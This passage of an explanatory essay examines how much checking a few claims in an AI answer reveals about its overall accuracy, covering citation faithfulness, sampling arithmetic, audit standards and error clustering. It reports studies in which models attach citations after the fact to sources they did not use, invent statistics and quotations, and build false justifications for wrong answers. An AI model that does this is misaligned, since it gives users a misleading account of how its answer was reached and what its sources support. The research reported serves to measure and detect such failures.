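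Components that summarized one page at a time were the most reliable, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output, depending on the system. AI-Q's searcher also wrote summaries that combined all the pages from a search, and those had errors 62% of the time. This fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation for their search-depth result, that problems begin when a model has to combine many pages. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of properly supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. Both gains are only slightly larger than each figure's standard error of roughly four points, so chance may account for part of them.

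By contrast, about 95% of the errors in reports from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, were unsupported statements. Often the orchestrator had attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

An answer can also take a real number from a source and misstate what it measures. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments and found 53 numbers that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of those cases, the value was in the files but belonged to something else. For example, an agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the new model with a result from the older model it was meant to beat. Searching a source for the number is therefore a poor test of whether the source supports the claim. The reader has to check what the number measures, which in a table means reading its row and column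 labels.

### Citations added after the fact

A citation can give a false picture of how the system reached its answer even when the source supports the claim. The system may have added the citation after the fact, without using the source to produce the claim.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the software retrieves a page that gives the answer as Berlin. One model reads the page and answers "Berlin". Another writes "Berlin" from memory and then cites the page because it agrees. The two answers are identical, so no reader can tell which model was faithful. Some systems are designed to look for supporting sources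 only after the model has written the answer.

To find out whether this happens in systems that cite as they write, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real users' questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase alone was not evidence, so a model that cited documents for their content should have ignored it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

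In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In the control, the model always cited documents again if it had already cited them for another sentence, which casts doubt on the 55% figure. When the researchers planted words in a relevant document that the model had not cited for the sentence, the words led the model to cite it in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set of web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

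Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original. Khan and Bhuyan point out that their result could also mean that models citing the document were following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really were in it.

A more direct test, from *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), replaced a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original value, it had relied on memory. When the passages put the first iPhone in 1967, one model answered 1967. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the correct date, 1037, and cited the altered passages for it.

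Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four models that cited regularly attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same as for claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depended on how wrong the false date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Some of what the test counts as ignoring the source is therefore a sensible refusal to believe an absurd date. Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. The two tests measure different things, the highest rates in the earlier study came from conditions designed to provoke the behavior, and, most important in their view, they corrected their own method. An early version of their test left the true date in the passages' titles, where the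 model could still read it, and gave rates of 12% to 22%.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the cause. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run to the other, and recorded which pieces changed whether it added a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The part of the model's state that represented the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that a model can decide to cite in a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. They located this process using simple questions with one-fact answers. When they strengthened the same parts of the model on 6,808 harder questions that draw on several documents, the share of answers that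 cited exactly the right documents rose, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. None of the experiments on after-the-fact citations included the strongest current models, so the rates in widely used products may be quite different.

Checking whether a source supports a claim cannot reveal that the model wrote the claim first and then chose a source that agreed with it. When Abbas and colleagues tested standard software for checking support, it did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages.

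A decision that supports the forfeiture rule is evidence for the rule however the model found the decision. It is only weak evidence that the model researched the question and would have changed its answer if the law had pointed the other way. A model that produced the rule from its training and then looked for a matching case would cite the 2014 decision even if a higher court had overruled it in 2019. To check whether it has been overruled, the tenant has to search for later decisions that mention it, which the answer's six links may not include.

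## How much a few checks can show

Suppose the tenant picks three of the 20 statements, reads their sources carefully and finds all three correct. If the tenant picked them at random, they can use simple arithmetic to work out how much this result shows about the other 17.

### The chance of missing every error

If 4 of the 20 statements are wrong, the first one the tenant picks has a 16 in 20 chance of being correct. If it is, 15 of the remaining 19 are correct, and if the second pick is also correct, 14 of the remaining 18 are. The probability that all three pass is therefore 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18, or 49%. About half the time, three checks would find nothing wrong with an answer in which a fifth of the statements are false. With six checks, the probability falls to 21%.

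Three checks are much better at catching a terrible answer. If 10 of the 20 statements were wrong, all three checks would pass about one time in ten, and if 16 were wrong, less than one time in 200. So a few checks suit Elizabeth's original purpose of ruling out obviously bad work, but they are poor at separating a good answer from a mediocre one.

The 49% is the probability that an answer with four errors passes. The tenant wants to know how likely an answer that has passed is to be free of errors, which also depends on how good answers of this kind usually are. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this the predictive value of a pass. If 100 of 200 answers have no errors and the other 100 have four each, all 100 flawless answers pass three checks, and so do 49 of the others. The tenant's answer is then one of 149 that passed, 100 of them flawless, so the chance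 that it is flawless rises from 50% to 67%. With six checks, it rises to 83%.

The same calculation shows that a fixed number of checks reveals less about a longer answer. Bańka and Chudziak consider an answer with two false claims and a reader who makes five checks. If the answer has 10 claims, it passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that an answer is reliable from 50% to 82%. Adding 70 true claims makes the flawed answer pass 88% of the time, and a pass then raises the chance only to 53%. To raise it to 80%, the reader would have to check 40 of the 80 claims. Their simulations matched these figures but used claims that people had already labeled true or false, so they tested the arithmetic, not real AI answers. They also treated every check as accurate and every claim as equally important.

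### What a clean result rules out

The tenant doesn't know how many statements are wrong, so it may be more useful to ask how high the error rate could be without the checks turning anything up. If a share r of the statements is wrong, one random check passes with probability 1 − r, and n checks all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate still in play:

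r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 45% of the statements were wrong, five random checks would all pass about one time in 20, because 0.55^5 is about 0.05. If more were wrong, all five would pass even less often. So when all five pass, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 45%.

| Checks, all clean | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
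| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |

The shortcut in the last column is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so r is very close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With fewer cases it sets the upper limit too high, and with three checks the limit is 100%.

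AI researchers use the exact version of this calculation. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) studied unsupported final claims by two language models. One model made none in 512 cases, which puts its rate below 0.6%. Another test also found no failures, but it had only 33 cases, so the upper limit was 8.7%.

The table slightly overstates the possible error rate in a short answer, because the checked statements make up a large share of it. In a 20-statement answer, five clean checks rule out nine or more errors, and ten rule out four or more, though three of the ten unchecked statements could still be wrong.

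The 45% limit after five clean checks is also not an estimate of how much of the remainder is false. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be on the safe side may make the results of later calculations worse. They recommend starting from what is already known. Suppose the tenant's earlier experience with similar answers amounts to having seen 2 errors in 20 statements. Adding five clean checks makes that 2 in 25, so a reasonable estimate falls from 10% to 8%.

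### Picking at random

All of this holds only if every statement had the same chance of being picked. If the four wrong statements are all about court decisions near the end of the answer, a tenant who checks the first three statements will miss them. Chen and colleagues found that, for computer-science papers, references near the top of a model's list tend to be more accurate than later ones. A random draw avoids the problem because an error is as likely to be picked as any other statement, wherever it appears. The tenant can number the statements and use a random number generator to pick three.

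Financial auditors face the same difficulty with thousands of invoices. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, requires that every item have a chance of being selected. The methods it lists include random sampling and taking, say, every hundredth item from a random starting point. One of its examples agrees with the rule of three. An auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's procedures, and finds no failures in 60 items, may conclude that the risk that the true rate is higher is acceptably low.

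Under the standard, an auditor testing a company's procedures should also ordinarily count any selected item that can't be tested as a failure. A tenant who draws the forfeiture rule, can't verify it and replaces it with an easier statement is no longer sampling at random, and the easier statement may be more likely to be right. If the tenant can't verify 6 of the 20 statements, three random picks will include at least one of those 6 68% of the time. A layperson who follows the auditors' rule will therefore usually count at least one failure in a legal answer like this.

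People can easily mistake a haphazard choice for a random one. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, looked at how seven large firms sample. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* distinguishes random selection, which uses a random number generator, from haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Haphazard samples carry a greater risk of bias, and in several audits the team had recorded its method as "random" when it was haphazard. A reader who scrolls through an answer and stops at three statements is selecting haphazardly at best.

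Even a perfect sample doesn't help if the person checking fails to recognize an error. Auditors treat this as a separate risk. If the tenant skims the sources and overlooks three errors in ten, an answer with 4 wrong statements out of 20 passes three checks 63% of the time, compared with 49% if the tenant recognizes every error checked.

### One wrong statement among 20

Now suppose that 19 of the 20 statements are correct and the wrong one is about when the 30 days begin. The argument for a full refund depends on that statement, so it fails even though only 5% of the statements are wrong. A tenant who checked three statements at random would miss the error 85% of the time, and one who checked ten would miss it half the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tenant would have to check 19.

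Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, created thousands of flawed answers by having a language model change just the most important fact in each. In a paragraph about Geronimo, for example, the model made him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The usual score, the share of an answer's statements that are correct, fell by only about 5% to 7%. When a question had one right answer, responses averaged about 22 statements, of which a model rated about four as vital.

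A low error rate is less reassuring when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on four, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 34% chance that at least one is wrong.

Long answers often contain an error somewhere, even when few of their claims are wrong. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about public companies and compared 77,272 claims from them with official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. If errors are independent, a memo with 50 claims, each with a 1.2% chance of being wrong, has a 1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ = 45% chance of containing at least one error. The chance is lower if errors tend to fall in the same memos. Luo and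 colleagues counted every contradiction, however minor, so many of the affected memos may still have sound conclusions, but a reader can't tell which ones without finding the error.

### Checking the load-bearing claims first

The tenant could instead check the four statements the refund depends on: the 30-day limit, its starting point, the date the list arrived and the forfeiture rule. This would catch the wrong starting point, as long as the tenant reads the statute correctly. Four random checks would catch it 20% of the time.

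The claims an answer most depends on may also be wrong more often than others. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's sources for support and another searched them for qualifications and counterevidence. An AI judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. For every system and set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially overstated, including about a quarter for GPT Sol 5.6, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Checking individual facts, whether or not they are picked at random, could miss this problem, because each fact may be correct while the conclusion goes further than the facts allow.

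Checkers can also choose claims they suspect are wrong. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) compared this with random choice in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had a stronger model recheck 300 claims from AI answers about heart disease that an automated checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 others (2%). All five errors were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

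The disputed claims yielded more errors from far fewer checks, but they could not be used alone to estimate how many of the 300 claims were wrong. Dividing the five errors by the 100 reviewed claims gives 5%, which is too high because disputed claims were overrepresented among those reviewed. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives 3.2%, and with so few errors, the plausible range is 0.7% to 6.7%. This estimate depends on the random sample of undisputed claims.

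Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, found a larger advantage for targeting in AI translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. AI models stronger than the translators scored each translation for risk. Reviewing the riskiest tenth would have caught 82% of the major errors, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because AI models also decided which errors were major and the sample contained more difficult passages than the whole collection. Scores from models of the same class as the translators were clearly less useful. A second chatbot asked to pick out doubtful statements should therefore be more useful if it is stronger than the one that wrote the answer.

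Auditors distinguish between the two kinds of checking. They may choose items for being large, unusual or risky, but under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". In the tenant's case, finding that the four statements the conclusion depends on are correct shows little about the other 16. If one of the four is wrong, the conclusion fails, but that doesn't mean a quarter of the answer is wrong.

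All seven firms in the FRC's review let auditors test key items first and then sample the rest. The tenant can do the same, although sampling the other 16 statements is worthwhile only if the tenant intends to rely on them. Checking the key statements first matters more when time is short, because the tenant wants the deposit back and has little use for an estimate of the answer's overall error rate.

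Targeted checking works only if the tenant can recognize which statements the answer's conclusion depends on, and the forfeiture rule may be too hard to verify without a lawyer. Neither method can find a missing statement, such as an exception for landlords who act in good faith. AS 2315 describes the same problem in auditing. Sampling the sales in a company's books will never reveal a sale that the company left out, so the auditor starts from shipping documents. The tenant can likewise read the whole section of the statute and look for exceptions that the answer doesn't mention.

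## Do the errors in one answer come together?

The tenant can learn something about the forfeiture rule by checking the 30-day limit only if the two statements share a cause that made both likely to be right or both likely to be wrong. Suppose each of the 20 statements has a 12% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the tenant knows this. If the tenant looks up three other statements, the forfeiture rule still has a 12% chance of being wrong, whether all three turn out to be right or all three wrong. If the tenant didn't know the rate, the checks would help to estimate it, and the unknown rate would itself be the shared cause.

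Errors in one answer can also share a more specific cause. For example, the AI system may have assumed that the tenant lives in another state, so that the limit, its starting point and the forfeiture rule all come from the wrong statute. The tenant would find the 30-day limit where the answer said it was, and would catch the mistake only by noticing that the statute is from another state. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a real case. An expert asked a system about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The system read BVI as "boundary value problem" and discussed the wrong kind of sound source.

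The subject of an answer can also be a shared cause of its errors. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi Arabia's data protection law and on the EU's much better known GDPR. Of 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. A state's housing statute may be more like the Saudi law than the GDPR in how much people have written about it. But a tenant who knows that the subject is obscure can trust the answer less before checking anything.

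### Sound and unsound answers

Suppose 80% of answers are sound, with 5% of their statements wrong, and the other 20% are unsound, with 40% wrong. The average error rate is still 12%, but the errors now cluster in some answers instead of spreading evenly over all of them. The tenant can't tell by reading the answer which kind it is, and picks statements to check at random.

Out of 1,000 such answers, 800 are sound, and about 686 of those would pass three checks (0.95³ = 86%). The other 200 are unsound, and about 43 of those would pass (0.6³ = 22%). About 43 of the 729 answers that pass are therefore unsound, so passing lowers the chance that the tenant's answer is unsound from 20% to 6%. A single check would fail for 120 of the 1,000 answers, 80 of them unsound, so if the tenant makes one check and it fails, the chance rises to 67%.

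The expected error rate in the remainder is an average of 5% and 40%, weighted by these chances:

| Result of the checks | Chance the answer is unsound | Expected share of the remainder that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 20% | 12% |
| One pass | 14% | 10% |
| Three passes | 6% | 7% |
| Two passes and one failure | 44% | 21% |
| One failure | 67% | 28% |

One failed check changes the chance that an answer is unsound more than three passes do. An unsound answer is eight times as likely as a sound one to fail a check (40% against 5%), but a sound answer is only about 1.6 times as likely as an unsound one to pass (95% against 60%), because most statements are correct in both kinds. After one failure, it would take five passes to bring the chance of an unsound answer back below 20%.

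Passes also have less room to help, because 5% of the unchecked statements would be wrong on average even if the tenant knew that the answer was sound. Three passes raise the chance that all 17 unchecked statements are correct from 33% to only 39%. After a failure, 72% of the unchecked statements would still be right on average, so the legal maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" doesn't apply.

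These results depend on how different the two kinds of answer are. If 10% of statements were wrong in sound answers and 20% in unsound ones, the average would still be 12%. But the tenant would learn almost nothing from the checks, because three passes would lower the expected error rate in the remainder only to 11.5%, and one failure would raise it only to about 13%.

### Models of a source's reliability

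Philosophers have built formal models of the same inference for witnesses and other sources. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat a source as either reliable, in which case it reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its reports are unrelated to the facts. A new report can therefore change both the probability that the claim is true and the probability that the source is reliable. The sound and unsound answers above differ less than these two kinds of source, since even an unsound answer is right more often than not.

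Erik Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) allows for any degree of reliability. A person starts with probabilities spread over all possible degrees and revises those probabilities after each report.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?*, used simulations to compare ways of judging a source of unknown quality. One is to check the source's claims against independent evidence of what is true, as the tenant does by opening the statute. Another is to trust the source more when it says what one already expected. A tenant who trusts the answer because it sounds right is using the second method, and may end up trusting the system because it shares the tenant's mistakes.

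All these models show how to reason about a source whose reliability is unknown, but we can't learn from them how much one AI answer differs from another.

### One error leading to another

Errors could cluster because a model builds on its own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that neither could work out in a single step, such as whether 9677 is a prime number. Both models usually answered yes or no first and, when wrong, made up a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, which is false. It answered no when asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false in this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

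Telling the models to think step by step made them much more accurate, and many current models already reason before answering. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it nearly always made a false claim that it could recognize as false on its own.

A newer experiment supports part of this account. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. When asked each question again on its own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, so they generally hadn't known the right answers.

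The drop may therefore not come from repairing the mistake. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may interrupt the model's elaboration, or that the model made up some of the later errors independently and happened to avoid them on a fresh attempt. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers had picked answers that contained errors.

Models can also hallucinate more when a false claim comes with an invented citation. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, gave three models false claims, with or without a made-up attribution such as "Experts at The Lancet Medical Journal claim that". GPT-4o-mini gave a hallucinated response to 24% of the bare claims and 64% of those with a randomly chosen attribution. The rates for the two smaller models rose by 15 and 19 percentage points.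 GPT-4.1 labeled the responses, and it was right only about 75% of the time on a separate test. The researchers also wrote the attributions into the prompts, so the experiment shows that models defer to a citation they are given. It doesn't show that inventing a citation causes a model to make more errors afterward.

Some errors seem to have no effect on what follows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies. They then falsified the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model write the rest again. About 91% of the later facts were correct in each version. In the unaltered biographies, a fact that followed an error was slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect was gone two facts later.

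These findings are compatible with the snowballing experiments, because little else in a biography depends on a birthday, whereas a false factorization is given only to support a false answer. In the tenant's case, few other statements depend on the year of the statute, but if the 30 days start from a different event than the answer says, every later sentence about the landlord's lateness is in doubt.

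Research agents have more opportunities to build on a mistake because they use early findings to decide what to do next. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) linked later errors to the earlier ones they followed from. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that set off others occurred in the first third of the work. This figure doesn't measure how many errors set off others.

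### Errors towards the end

If errors led to more errors, they should become more frequent as an answer goes on. The evidence on this conflicts. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had 11 open models write long answers from memory and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or not. For nearly every model, the share of unsupported claims rose from the start of an answer to its end. In Qwen3-32B's answers to one set of questions, it rose from about 11% to roughly two and a half times that.

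*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic rise in the share of unsupported claims in answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Chakrabarti tested the same model on questions from the same collection and found that this share nearly doubled. Length may explain part of the disagreement, because Vazhentsev and colleagues had too few answers with more than 12 claims to draw conclusions about them. They also removed about a fifth of the claims for being too vague to check alone. Chakrabarti's result for that collection is based on only 48 questions, so chance could have affected it more.

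Even a rise wouldn't prove that one error leads to another. In the GPT-4o biographies, 94.5% of facts were correct when the model wrote about 100 words and 90.5% when it wrote about 500. After testing several explanations, the researchers concluded that the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. The first few statements in such an answer could all be correct without sharing a cause that also affects the last few.

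### Answers that are worse throughout

Errors can also cluster without causing one another, if some answers are worse than others throughout. The GPT-4o correlations can't show this, because the calculation compares each fact with the average for its own biography. If every second fact in one biography were wrong and none in another, the correlations would not reflect that difference.

Chakrabarti also compared neighboring claims, which is closer to what the tenant needs. In answers by Qwen3-8B, a claim was unsupported 65% of the time when the claim before it was unsupported and 23% of the time when the claim before it was supported, a ratio of 2.85. The figures in the example of sound and unsound answers are 28% and 10%, a ratio of 2.9, so errors cluster about as strongly in the invented answers as in the real ones. But the example's figures apply to any two statements in an answer, while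 Chakrabarti's apply only to adjacent ones.

Much of that clustering comes from the topic. Some questions are so easy for a model that nearly every claim in the answer is right, and others are so hard that nearly every claim is wrong. When Chakrabarti left out answers whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, the figures moved closer together, to 50% and 29%. The first pair of figures is more relevant to a tenant who doesn't know how hard the question is, because a failed lookup is partly evidence that it is hard.

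Chakrabarti's analysis also estimates how much support varies between answers after allowing for a claim's position. By these estimates, if a typical answer by Qwen3-32B has support for 75% of its claims, an answer one standard deviation worse would have support for about 47%, and an answer one standard deviation better would have support for about 91%. The differences were larger for biographies, probably because models know much more about some people than others.

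These numbers are uncertain, partly because nobody checked Claude's labels by hand. If Claude tended to find nothing about an obscure person, it might have marked a run of true claims as unsupported. The models were also small and had no web access. Among the four models compared this way, clustering was stronger in the larger ones, but none had more than 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the systems most people use.

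Two other sets of answers suggest weaker clustering. Fewer of the AI agents' investment memos contained a contradicted claim than independent errors would produce, so the errors were somewhat concentrated, though differences in memo length could explain part of the gap.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic answers with the errors marked, shows no clustering by this kind of calculation. About 55% of the answers had no errors, and 22% of the faulty ones had more than one. If the errors had been scattered at random, with the same share of answers left error-free, about 27% of the faulty ones would have had more than one. This comparison may understate clustering, though, because a single marked error can cover a long stretch of text and a short answer has little room for a second.

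### Bad citations and other errors

None of this establishes that a citation is a good thing to check. No published study seems to have measured directly whether a bad citation predicts false statements elsewhere in the same answer.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) comes closest to testing whether errors in one answer come together. Three open models used search tools to answer unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. One answer gave roughly the right efficacy for an mRNA vaccine but cited a study about eyes. Jeong then tested whether answers with such a citation were also worse at backing up the claims that a good answer needed to support. Across 879 answers, there was no detectable link (risk ratio 1.07, where 1 means no link; 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31).

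That leaves room for a modest link but probably not a strong one. Jeong thinks the failure lies in attaching the wrong source to a claim, not in reasoning, which would explain why it is weak evidence about the rest of the answer. However, the study measured whether evidence backed the claims, not whether they were true.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 real questions to ten AI systems with web search and published grades for 761,495 of the citations in their answers. An AI judge scored how faithfully each sentence reflected its source and whether the source was a suitable type for the subject. It found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable one. From the published breakdown, about 6.6% did both, compared with the 8.3% expected if the two faults were unrelated. A tenant who sees a blog among the sources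 therefore has no extra reason to suspect that the answer misrepresented it.

For one of the ten systems, 13.1% of citations failed, and 62.9% of answers contained at least one failure. Answers averaged 12.7 citations, so if failures were independent, about 83% of answers should have contained one. The lower observed share suggests that failures cluster considerably in the same answers. But the researchers could grade only about 60% of all the citations they collected. If the 12.7 average includes ungraded citations in the same proportion, the expected share falls to about 66%, and most of the apparent clustering disappears.

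A researcher could answer this question using the individual grades. They would pick one graded citation at random from each answer, then calculate how often the other citations failed, separately for answers whose chosen citation passed and answers whose chosen citation failed. These two measured rates would replace the invented 10% and 28%.

The comparison would have to cover one system at a time. The share of misrepresented sources ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the ten systems, so pooling them would make errors look clustered just because some systems are worse than others. The tenant already knows which system wrote the answer, so they would learn nothing new from that clustering. Shuffling the grades among one system's answers in the same subject, while keeping the number of citations in each answer fixed, would show how large a gap arises by chance.

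Even then, the grades show only whether cited sentences match their sources. To learn whether failed citations predict false uncited statements, someone would also have to check the uncited statements in a sample of the same answers.

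## Are the easily checked parts like the rest?

Even if the errors in an answer tend to come together, the tenant may be looking in the wrong place for them. The objection runs as follows:

1. Readers check the claims they can check quickly.
2. Those claims are mostly names, dates, numbers and the existence of sources.
3. AI models make fewer mistakes on such claims than on obscure facts and matters of interpretation.
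4. The rest of an answer is therefore usually worse than a clean check suggests.

Suppose 10 of the tenant's 20 statements are easy to check and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, while the other 10 each have a 22% chance. The average is 12%, as in the earlier example. If the tenant checked five of the easy statements, he would find no errors 90% of the time. Even if he checked all ten easy statements and found nothing wrong, the other ten would still contain about two errors on average.

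Readers have good reason to stick to claims that are quick to check, because the others take much longer. For *HalluHard*, a test of how often AI models make unsupported claims, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took them around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, the blogger who spot-checked books, reported on Aceso Under Glass that thoroughly checking one paragraph of a published paper took 10 to 20 hours. It is less clear whether claims that are quick to check are also more accurate.

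### Right names, wrong interpretation

The most direct evidence for the objection comes from journalism. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three AI tools on the kind of document research reporters do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers) and wrote five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about the arguments in a single court case, with page numbers for the testimony.

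Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered each question three times, with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it answered each question twice. One researcher read the 40 answers sentence by sentence, looking for anything the documents did not support.

Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one such error. NotebookLM, which cites the documents as it writes, made errors in 2 of its 15 answers, and the other two tools made errors in 40% of theirs. The answers with errors averaged 1.5 each for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini, or about 36 errors in all. If these had fallen at random, about 16 answers would have had none, but 28 had none. So the errors clustered, partly because some tools did worse than others.

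That clustering would not have helped a reader who looked up names and figures, because the tools rarely got those wrong. Most of the errors were either unsupported descriptions of a document, such as "written for a general audience", or opinions without their attribution, such as a senator's view at a hearing stated as a fact about TikTok. In one of the worst errors, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited never mentioned. Checking names and numbers would have given much the same result for the 12 faulty answers as for the 28 sound ones, so by Melchior's standard it doesn't check the interpretation at all.

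Quotations are an exception. Several of the errors were invented quotations, and a reader can search a document for a quotation in seconds.

The study is small and covers a single topic. Only one person judged the answers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed about what counts as over-interpretation. Hagar and colleagues treat their results as a guide to the types of error, not as precise rates. The tools were also given the documents, so they could easily copy names and numbers, unlike a model writing from memory.

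### Real papers, invented contents

*HalluHard* covers models with and without web search. Fan and colleagues asked models difficult questions in law, medicine, research and coding, and told them to cite sources for their factual claims. For each claim they sampled outside coding, an automated judge looked for the cited source, read it, and decided separately whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. These are the results for the research questions. I calculated the last column from the published rates:

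| Model | Reference fails | Content unsupported | Content unsupported when the reference is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

With search, 47% of GPT-5.2's claims passed both tests. Finding that a claim's reference is correct raises that chance to only 51%. A correct reference is therefore weak evidence for the claim it is attached to, and it is unlikely to be better evidence for the rest of the answer.

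Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the paper. In one of their examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but wrongly said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Fan and colleagues also asked models about little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about artworks and papers that did not exist. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and more likely to make up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has usually seen a little about an obscure work, which is enough to encourage a guess. This fits the earlier findings that models reproduce much-cited papers well and little-cited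 ones badly.

These rates come from questions that Fan and colleagues chose for their difficulty, and half of the research questions concerned papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of contents.

### Facts that change

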